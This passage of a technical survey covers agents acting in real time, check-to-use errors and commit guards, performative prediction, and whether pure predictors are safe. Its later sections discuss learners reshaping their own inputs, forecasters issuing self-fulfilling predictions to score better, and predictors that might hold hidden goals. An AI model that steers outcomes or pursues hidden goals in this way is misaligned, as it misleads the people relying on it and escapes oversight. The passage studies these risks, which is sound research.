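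The real-time loop has one of its origins in earlier work on reinforcement learning. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent exactly one time step to choose each action. If π is the agent's policy, the agent and environment together change according to

Pr(s′, a′ | s, a) = T(s, a, s′) · π(a′ | s, a)

The environment moves from s to s′ under the action a, which the agent chose one step earlier. Meanwhile, the agent chooses its next action a′ without seeing s′. To choose well, it needs to know a as well as s. For example, if the mail robot is in the hallway and already moving to the office, its next action should be to hand over the mail, but that action would be useless if the robot were standing still.

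Ramstedt and Pal prove that treating the state-action pair (s, a) as the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. The problem is equivalent to an MDP in which every action takes effect one step late. An agent that needs more than one step to choose an action has to split its computation into stages that each fit into a step.

Delay hurts an agent's decisions in two ways. Its information is older by the time it acts, which no policy can prevent. It may also choose an action as if the environment had not changed in the meantime, which it can avoid by predicting the state in which the action will take effect. For example, a robot that knows it needs three time steps to decide can apply the prediction step from filtering three times before it chooses.

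In simulated control tasks, Ramstedt and Pal found that a standard learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, performed worse when they added the one-step delay. They attributed this to the algorithm having to learn from experience that its actions took effect late. They built knowledge of the delay into a new algorithm, which performed better.

### The cost of thinking time

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured how thinking time affects language-model agents that use a simulated smartphone. The agent uses 101 tools to operate the phone's 12 apps, which include email, a calendar and cab booking. Messages and other events arrive on their own schedule, and the simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text.

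In one task, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting that day to ask who is ordering the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, it has to order one itself. A program compares every action that changes something on the phone with a human-written solution and checks that the agent acted in time. Slowness would matter even in a semidynamic environment, where only the clock moves, but here replies can also arrive while the agent is thinking.

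OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on ordinary tasks when it reasoned more, but worse on tasks with time limits:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Long sequences of actions | Tasks with time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then reran the timed tasks without counting the time the models took to generate text. GPT-5 on the high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the tasks, but it was too slow to complete any of them in time. It failed the other two thirds even when generation time didn't count. Some of those failures may come from the software around the model, which allowed only one action at a time although some tasks call for several at once.

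These models date from 2025. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a shooting game, with their extended reasoning turned off. In the single-player level, the agent collects coins while turrets fire at it, and is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Median response time | Turn-based | Updates every 250 ms | Updates every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
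| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, run locally | 0.3 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Simple rule-based program | almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best player when the game waited for it to act. When the game updated every 250 milliseconds, Gemini scored less than a much smaller model and less than a program following fixed rules. This was partly because its decisions were outdated, but also because it made far fewer moves, acting on only about one update in 13.

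Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning per decision, which raised its median response time to 5.9 seconds. In a cooperative level, these additions improved its play when the game waited, but they hardly helped at 250 milliseconds and made its play worse at 40 milliseconds. The same additions helped a small local model in real time because its median response time stayed below 0.2 seconds.

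### Reacting and planning at the same time

One remedy is to use two models, so that one can act while the other is reasoning. Wen and colleagues tested this in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games: Snake, Freeway (crossing a road) and Overcooked (cooking). They measure time in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model generates one after another, so that the results don't depend on hardware. The game updates after a fixed number of tokens, set between 4,000 and 32,000.

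They first tested each kind of agent alone. A *reactive* agent, running DeepSeek V3, answered within every update. A *planning* agent, running the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, could think across several updates before producing a series of moves. The reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time between updates shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000.

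A game of Snake shows both weaknesses. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent worked out that the food was a trap, but the snake had moved in the meantime, so the plan no longer fitted its position and it hit a wall.

Wen and colleagues' combined system, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. The planner reasons continuously. Towards the end of each update, the reactive model chooses a move based on the latest position and whatever the planner has written so far, so it doesn't have to wait for a finished plan. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder, and from 0.90 to 0.58 as the available time became shorter.

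AgileThinker also uses more computation than either agent alone, which may explain part of its advantage. The games also move much more slowly than real traffic. At the speed of DeepSeek's service, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. When Wen and colleagues timed the games by the clock instead of by tokens, with an update every six minutes, AgileThinker again won all three comparisons, scoring 0.88 in Freeway against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planning agent. This supports using tokens as a substitute for time.

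Robot builders face the same choice at higher speeds. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retriever* that a robot stalls if its controller waits for a slow model, and may act on outdated information if it doesn't. Their system gives each part of the robot's software its own clock and specifies which past readings that part may use. In their example, a model that runs twice a second outputs a short series of future movements each time, so a controller running 200 times a second always has a movement to carry out.

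### Training with a running clock

AgileThinker's designers have to decide in advance how much time the reactive model gets. The best share was about 5,000 of every 8,000 tokens in Freeway, but about 2,000 in the other two games. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model to decide for itself when to stop thinking. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and made three changes to the usual turn-based training:

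- The model practised in games that kept moving while it reasoned.
- New observations entered its context while it was still reasoning. Otherwise it would go on reasoning about a *stale state*, meaning information that was true when the model read it but may no longer be.
- The clock started slowly, at 1,600 tokens per update, and became faster every 40 training steps. To reach 50 tokens per update, the interval shrank by about 20% each time.

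They added the changes one at a time in Snake. The table gives average scores out of 1 for the kinds of task used in training and for a new kind, with either 200 or 50 tokens per update.

| | Familiar tasks, 200 | Familiar tasks, 50 | New task, 200 | New task, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based training | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| + practice in real time | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| + observations while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
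| + gradually faster clock | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Practice in real time made the largest difference overall. Fresh observations helped most when the agent had 200 tokens, perhaps because an agent with only 50 has little time to use them. Since each row builds on the one above, the table doesn't show how much the faster clock would help by itself.

Schneider and colleagues also looked at how agents lost a Frogger task that was not part of their training, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back. With 50 tokens per update, the results were:

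| Training | Won | Lost through a bad move | Lost while not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real-time, with reasoning cut off at every update | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Real-time, with all three changes | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The agent with turn-based training never made a bad move, but it lost every game because a car hit the frog while the agent was thinking. Forcing an agent to act at every update prevented this, but its rushed moves were often wrong.

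All three agents started from the same model and played with the same clock, so the difference between winning 0% and 69.3% of games comes from training. Slowness can account for at most the remaining 31 points, and better training might reduce them further. When Schneider and colleagues allowed 400 tokens per update, the agent with all three changes won 94.6% of its games, so most of the remaining losses seem to come from having too little time to think. For this model and this game, training in an environment that pauses while the agent thinks lowered the win rate more than slowness did.

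GPT-5 scored 34.4 points higher on Gaia2 when its thinking time didn't count against the clock. That gap includes both the loss from slowness and the loss it might have recovered with practice, and Gaia2's results can't separate the two. Some of the loss was clearly avoidable, since the same model scored 5.2% under the normal clock when it reasoned less.

Schneider and colleagues caution that they tested one small model in two simple games. Their method of speeding up the clock gradually is also difficult to reproduce outside a simulator, because nobody can slow down real traffic while a system is still learning.

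### Checking a condition and then acting on it

Even an agent that reads every new observation has a delay between its last observation and its action. Computer scientists call this delay the gap from *time of check to time of use*. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the term to language-model agents, which act through tool calls (requests to other programs). One call reads or checks something, and a later call relies on the result. If the environment changes between the two, the later call acts on a state that no longer exists.

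Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the resulting error for agents that use a web browser. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u its state when the agent acts. An action a goes wrong if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Bind(a, s) is the item or value that action a refers to in state s. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500, but the price rises to $700 while the agent is deciding. The "buy" button hasn't moved, but pressing it now means accepting the $700 price. If only a headline elsewhere on the page had changed, the first half of the condition would hold but not the second, and the purchase would still be what the user wanted.

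Ordinary web pages change like this all the time, as prices refresh, login codes expire and parts of the page load late. Jiang and colleagues point out that a browser gives an agent no standard way to freeze the page while it computes its next action.

The classic defence is to make the check and the action *atomic*, meaning that nothing can happen between them. Lilienthal and Hong approximate this by combining two tool calls into one, so that the model does no reasoning in between. In a simulated Slack workspace, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They also tried rewriting the user's request so that the agent would plan more carefully, but this only reduced the number of plans with a risky gap from 55 to 53, out of 66 tasks.

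Jiang and colleagues add a check just before each action. While the agent plans, their program records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. About a tenth of a second still passes between the check and the action. The program ignores purely cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but it would cancel the ticket purchase if a headline had changed.

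### Which changes should stop an action

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such checks stop an action unnecessarily. Its benchmark, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations an agent might carry out on a company's computer systems, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. The benchmark pairs changes that make the operation unsafe with changes that don't matter.

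A *commit guard* is a check that the database makes as part of writing the agent's change, so the check and the write are atomic. Zheng and colleagues compared guards that look for any change in the system, for a new version number on the record the agent read, or for a violation of the conditions that make the operation safe. In one example, the agent wants to promote a snapshot of some data, which has passed validation and is at version 17:

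| Change before the agent writes | Any-change guard | Version guard | Safety-condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation and moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit field and the snapshot moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

They tested each guard on 3,520 scripted decisions in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In 1,600 of these, a harmless change occurred just before the write.

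| | Unsafe writes, out of all decisions | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before writing | 45.5% | 0% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Safety-condition guard | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check because Zheng and colleagues timed every change to fall between the check and the write. When up to 16 other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check ended in an unsafe write, compared with 66.0% of attempts without a check under one of the busiest settings. Narrowing the gap between the check and the write can therefore prevent most accidental errors. But the gap in this database was typically less than a millisecond, and a browser agent with a gap of a tenth of a second would be exposed for more than a hundred times as long.

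Unnecessary blocks interfere most with tasks when harmless changes are common. When 70% of the random changes were harmless and 16 programs were writing, tasks ended safely and successfully in 77.8% of attempts with the safety-condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the any-change guard. A task counted as complete even if another program did the work, so these figures don't measure how much the agent achieved.

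The version guard's result also depends on where the version number comes from. The table's 0% for scripted decisions was measured on requests with the correct number. Zheng and colleagues then replayed 3,456 requests written by three small language models. When the guard used the number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, but none did when it used the number that the *runtime* (the program that carries out the model's tool calls) had recorded at the time of reading.

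Models sometimes copy the version number wrongly. Suppose a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its request. If the snapshot then fails validation and moves to version 18, the guard compares 18 with 18, finds no difference and allows the promotion. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Models that copied the number faithfully had an unsafe-write rate of 1.1% or less.

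A model's confidence cannot replace a guard. Zheng and colleagues asked each model how sure it was, and the answers predicted unsafe writes little better than chance. This is unsurprising, because the change that makes a write unsafe happens after the model's last observation.

An agent may also try again after a block. Zheng and colleagues showed four models cases in which no retry was safe and varied the explanation:

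| What the model learned after the block | Share of blocks after which the model tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated reading of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current state of the record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition had failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

A guard would still have to block these retries, but a better explanation prevents most of them from happening.

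### Conditions that nobody listed

The safety-condition guard looks best in all these comparisons, but it can only check conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested five hazards that they had deliberately left out of its conditions:

- another program starts using a file that the agent is about to delete
- an approval expires before the agent grants someone access
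- a newer snapshot is promoted first
- someone else has already started replacing the same password or key
- the computing quota runs out before the agent expands a job

The guard allowed the unsafe action in every trial. The version and any-change guards blocked three of the hazards because those hazards changed the record that the agent had read. Both guards missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which the database stored in other tables that even the any-change guard's counter did not cover.

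Neither approach is better in all cases. A version guard blocks an action whenever the record has changed, so it can catch a hazard that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks many actions unnecessarily. A safety-condition guard checks only the listed conditions and treats any other change as harmless, much as a STRIPS planner assumes that whatever an action's description leaves out stays the same. It scored perfectly in the main test, but the researchers knew the relevant conditions for those tasks in advance.

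Adding a missing condition doesn't always solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues extended the guard for deleting files to also check whether any program was using the file. This worked if the other program had finished registering its use before the deletion began. If the registration and deletion overlapped, the guard could read the database as it was before the registration, and it allowed the deletion in all 100 trials.

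They fixed this with a *lock*, which only one program can hold at a time. The program registering its use of the file and the agent deleting it had to take the lock first. The deletion then waited for the registration to finish, and stopped when a check showed that the file was in use. None of the 100 overlapping trials ended in an unsafe deletion, and the typical time for a deletion with no conflict rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

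While the agent holds the lock, other programs can't change what it has checked, so the agent is working in a turn-based environment. But this only works if every program that could make a relevant change has to take the same lock. A company can arrange this within its own database, but not for changes made by outside websites, share markets or the weather.

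## Effects an AI system has without choosing an action

While an agent holds a lock on a database record, other programs that need the record have to wait. The agent causes this delay, and it lasts longer if the agent thinks for longer, but "make other programs wait" is not on its list of actions. A Markov decision process (MDP) includes only the actions that the modeller specified, so a system can change the world in ways that are not actions in the model.

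### What counts as an action

Suppose a program manages a bridge. Every morning it publishes a forecast of how many cars will cross that day, and it can also close a lane. It can affect the world through:

- *chosen outputs*, which the program selects for their consequences, such as closing a lane to reduce traffic
- *side channels*, which are effects of running the program at all, such as using electricity, taking time and occupying a computer that someone else needs
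- *informational outputs*, which should only tell people something, such as the forecast

A no-op removes only the chosen outputs. If the program leaves the lanes alone, it still uses electricity and drivers still read its forecast.

Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent that is part of its environment affects it whenever it computes anything, so side channels never disappear completely. Most of these effects are too small to matter, and a modeller can add the others to the transition function, as the real-time loop does with thinking time. Informational outputs are harder to model because their effects depend on how people react.

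### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is *performative* if publishing it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020.

Suppose drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so that

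cars = 1,000 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 1,000 brings only 500 cars. The only forecast that comes true is 1,000 / 1.5, or about 667.

A forecaster with no model of how drivers react can still converge on this number by retraining. If it first publishes 0 and then always publishes the latest count, its next forecasts are 1,000, 500, 750, 625 and so on. The forecasts alternate above and below 667, and each is half as far from it as the one before.

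If each additional car in the forecast keeps 1.2 cars away instead of 0.5, the self-consistent forecast is about 455, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value. A forecaster that starts at 450 then publishes 460, 448, 462 and 445, and eventually alternates between 1,000, which keeps every car away, and 0, which brings them all back.

To state this generally, let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of the data after people have reacted to the model, and ℓ the loss, which measures the model's error on a data point Z. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains, there are two standards for a good model:

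- θ_PS is *performatively stable* if θ = θ_PS minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data from D(θ_PS).
- θ_PO is *performatively optimal* if θ = θ_PO minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data from D(θ).

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces. Finding an optimal model also requires considering how the data would change under each alternative.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

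ε < γ / β

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in θ. The *strong convexity* γ is the loss's least upward curvature around its minimum, and the *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error of the bridge forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity has to be below 1, which is true for a reaction of 0.5 but not for 1.2.

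The condition is a poor fit for neural networks because their parameters can change a lot while their predictions stay almost the same. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems. In the bridge example with the stronger reaction, a forecaster that starts at 450 and averages the last two counts publishes 460, 454, 452, 457 and 455, so its forecasts settle down.

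In the bridge example, 667 is optimal as well as stable, because its error is zero. The two standards come apart if the forecast also affects how regular the traffic is. Suppose drivers react by 0.5 on average, but the number of cars varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 30% of the forecast. The expected squared error is then

(1.5 × forecast − 1,000)² + (0.3 × forecast)²

The stable forecast is still 667, with an error of 40,000. The optimal forecast is 641, with an error of about 38,460, although 679 cars will then come on average. A forecaster that minimises its error would announce about 38 fewer cars than it expects, because a lower forecast makes the traffic easier to predict.

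Stability can also be a poor standard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the model with the highest expected loss. For example, suppose a fund announces that it will buy θ shares, which raises the price by 0.8θ. The fund earns θ times the price rise, minus a cost of θ²/2. If it always chooses the purchase that would be best if the last price rise were repeated, it buys 20% less each time, and its purchases and earnings shrink to zero. Buying any other amount θ would earn it 0.3θ². But the fund could earn this only by moving the market, and its regulator may not want it to learn to do that.

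### Learners that shift their own inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms start to change their own inputs when this makes their task easier. They call an incentive to do so *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it after enough training.

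In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in return for an easier task later.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, large populations often failed the test, especially when replacements were frequent. The measure of performance had not changed, but a learner that had already made its task easier was more likely to score well and be copied.

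A second test gave similar results. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The agents were supposed to maximise only their present reward, so they should never have cooperated. Agents trained with population-based training often did. So did agents trained with Q-learning and no population, which cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The Q-learning agents mostly repeated their previous move, so they tended to cooperate at the same steps at which they received the reward for having cooperated before.

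As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited a different learner. This largely worked in both tests but not in a simulated news service, where the articles users saw changed their interests and affected whether they came back. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also made users change faster. Among learners with an accuracy above 60%, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it can't show how large the effect is in a real service.

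Later theoretical work found that the incentive exists even for a single prediction. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens when it does. In their example, a newspaper's AI announces a probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the true probability becomes

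p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Announcing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes that number true. A common proper rule, the quadratic score, gives the following results:

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | **0.892** |

Announcing that a bank run is certain scores highest. The announcement slightly overstates the probability of a run, but it makes the outcome easier to predict by nearly guaranteeing one.

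Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule (one where only the honest report scores best) has this problem in some cases, even when there is only one self-fulfilling forecast. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to a self-fulfilling forecast. They prove this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

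### Is a system that only predicts safe?

*Scientist AI* is a plan for an advanced system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI agents. The simplest argument that such a predictor is safe because it doesn't act has five premises:

1. The system affects the world only through its predictions.
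2. A prediction describes the world without changing it.
3. A system trained to be accurate gains nothing by steering the world.
4. A system that gained nothing by steering the world in training won't steer it afterwards.
5. People won't use its predictions to do harm.

Side channels make the first premise false, though this may be harmless. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test for the harmful case. The tester tells the model that a certain meaningless output would alter its computer to give it more of what it may be pursuing, then checks whether the model produces that output.

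The second premise is false whenever people act on what they read. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that this is not a defect, because people consult a predictor so that its answer can influence them. The argument for safety therefore cannot rely on this premise.

The bank-run example contradicts the third premise, but only for a predictor whose score depends on what happens after people read its answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this dependence with *consequence-invariant* training, in which the predictor learns from a fixed set of data and the results of publishing its answers never affect the current round of training. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by how accurate each proved after release. This matters because, in Krueger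 and colleagues' populations, selecting between learners was enough to reveal the incentive.

The rule removes the reward for steering, but the results of one round can still enter the data for a later one. If developers retrain the bridge forecaster every day on the previous day's traffic, each round may satisfy the rule while the series of forecasts still changes the traffic.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Training could produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident, or one that imitates the goals of the people whose writing it learned from. To discourage imitation, Bengio and colleagues' data would distinguish "this person wrote that X" from "X is true". For accidental goals, they prove the bound

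Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

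These figures are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the same danger in answer after answer. One objection is that a single hidden goal could produce all of these errors at once, so the combination may be much less rare than if the errors were independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern is rare whatever its cause, and that a hidden goal would tend to show up in the explanations the system has to give, though they accept that a predictor may hold beliefs it can't put into words. The case for safety depends on whether C and R are as small as the theorem requires.

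The fifth premise is about people, and no way of training the predictor can guarantee it. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, harm from honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that use the predictor as a component.

### Scoring only the predictions nobody reads

An earlier proposal uses a different method to stop a predictor from gaining by steering. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a *counterfactual oracle*. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle receives a score of zero. Its reward is

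R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the machine hid the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer o with the outcome F. Since an answer that people read never earns anything, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because the state of the actual world no longer affects the reward.

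The drawback is that the answer may be wrong once people read it. If 1,000 cars cross the bridge on days without a forecast, the oracle will predict 1,000, but only 500 will cross once people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise earn 6 earned 7.8 after the oracle published a prediction of 6. The self-consistent prediction, which would have matched the profit after publication, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

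Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows that its assumption is false. This is a serious problem for a traffic forecast but a much smaller one for a warning. If a city asks what will go wrong with the bridge, it wants to know what would happen if it ignored the answer, so that it can prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point, noting that predictions of future risks should be self-negating.

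The method also limits which questions people can ask. An oracle cannot learn to predict whether a medical treatment will work unless someone tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict what happens after they read the second one's answer.

Heitzig would still ask a predictor the ordinary question of what will happen once people have read its answer, but would not let it choose among self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, when 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each become accurate if announced. A predictor that picks one of them is making a decision about her company. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to a program around the predictor, and the program follows explicit rules that people can inspect.

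Heitzig's predictor instead reports a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule fixes in advance. In simple cases, the set ranges from the probability if the predictor gives no answer to the probability that repeated forecasting would reach. If the start-up's chance would be 0.3 without an answer and repeated forecasting would lower it to 0.1, the predictor reports the range from 0.1 to 0.3. The report still affects the founder, and it leaves out 0.9, which would also have come true if reported. A variant includes every self-fulfilling value. The predictor no longer chooses which future to bring about, but the rule may still lead to a worse one than was available.

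### When the environment changes the agent

The standard model also leaves out ways the environment can change the agent itself. In an MDP, the environment can change an agent's observations and rewards, but the agent's policy is not part of the state. In a real office, a technician can replace the mail robot's software, and a power cut can erase its memory.

Orseau and Ring remove this separation in two stages. A *space-embedded* agent gives up the assumption that its program and memory are out of the environment's reach. At each step it proposes its own next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. A *space-time-embedded* agent also gives up the assumption that it runs on a computer outside the environment. Its value is

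V(π₍<t₎) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₍<t₎) · [γₜ u(π₍1:t₎) + V(π₍1:t₎)]

where πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at time t, and the sum runs over every possible content. The environment's rules ρ give the probability of each one, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ is the weight given to time t.

This formula contains no actions. The designers choose only the initial program, and the environment computes everything after that. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a pattern of cells in a grid that changes by fixed rules, and it has to keep a vital part of itself intact while other patterns move towards it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

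*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys other problems that arise when the agent is part of the world. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she wants to change. Emmy has no fixed channels for input and output, is too small to hold a complete model of her world, has to reason about herself, and consists of parts that can change. Demski and Garrabrant therefore give up the assumption that outcomes are a function of actions the agent supplies from outside.

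Without that assumption, even an easy choice can become difficult. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The probability that it takes the $10 is then zero, so calculating what would happen if it did means dividing zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof may do worse, by proving that taking the $10 would earn it nothing and therefore taking the $5. The statement it proved is then true, but only because the agent didn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

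Two papers from 2025 study agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Both start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI treats its actions as outside inputs that need no explanation. Wyeth and Hutter drop this assumption and have the agent predict actions and observations as a single sequence.

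Wyeth and Hutter prove that such an agent can fail in a very simple environment, where each observation just repeats the agent's last action. The probability it assigns to the correct observations falls towards zero for some sequences of actions. These sequences are a worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them. A standard correction, which makes the agent's probabilities add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment.

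*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces the environment with a *universe* that includes the agent. It drops the assumption that an agent can learn nothing about the rest of the world from its own behaviour. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among the possibilities the agent considers. The paper uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle to construct idealised agents that meet this condition.

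The difference matters when two copies of an agent play the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its copy's move as independent of its own will defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agent expects its copy to make the same move as it does, so it cooperates. Causal decision theorists object that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues accept this, but they argue that an agent should still use its own choice as evidence about its copy's.

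## Doing nothing as a standard of comparison

An agent always has some effect on the environment it is part of, so it can't obey an instruction to have no effects. Designers usually want the agent to do its task and leave everything else alone. For example, a cleaning robot should cross the room without breaking the vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that listing everything the robot should leave alone is as hard as listing everything an action doesn't change (the frame problem).

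In work that dates mostly from 2017 to 2021, researchers tried penalising an agent for any change it made to the world, so that they would not have to list the changes it should avoid. Because the world also changes by itself, they needed something to compare it with, and they usually chose the world in which the agent does nothing.

### A price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

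total reward = task reward − β · d(s; b)

Here s is the actual state after the agent's action, b is the *baseline* (the state to compare it with), and d measures how far apart they are. The weight β determines how much reward the agent needs to gain to justify a given change. If walking around the vase takes only a little longer, the penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette no matter how much the user wanted it.

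### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if the agent is the only source of change, but Krakovna and colleagues use a simulated sushi restaurant to show how it fails otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But the starting state can't be restored once the diner has eaten the sushi, so an agent judged against that state takes the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, which means preventing changes that would, and should, have happened without the agent.

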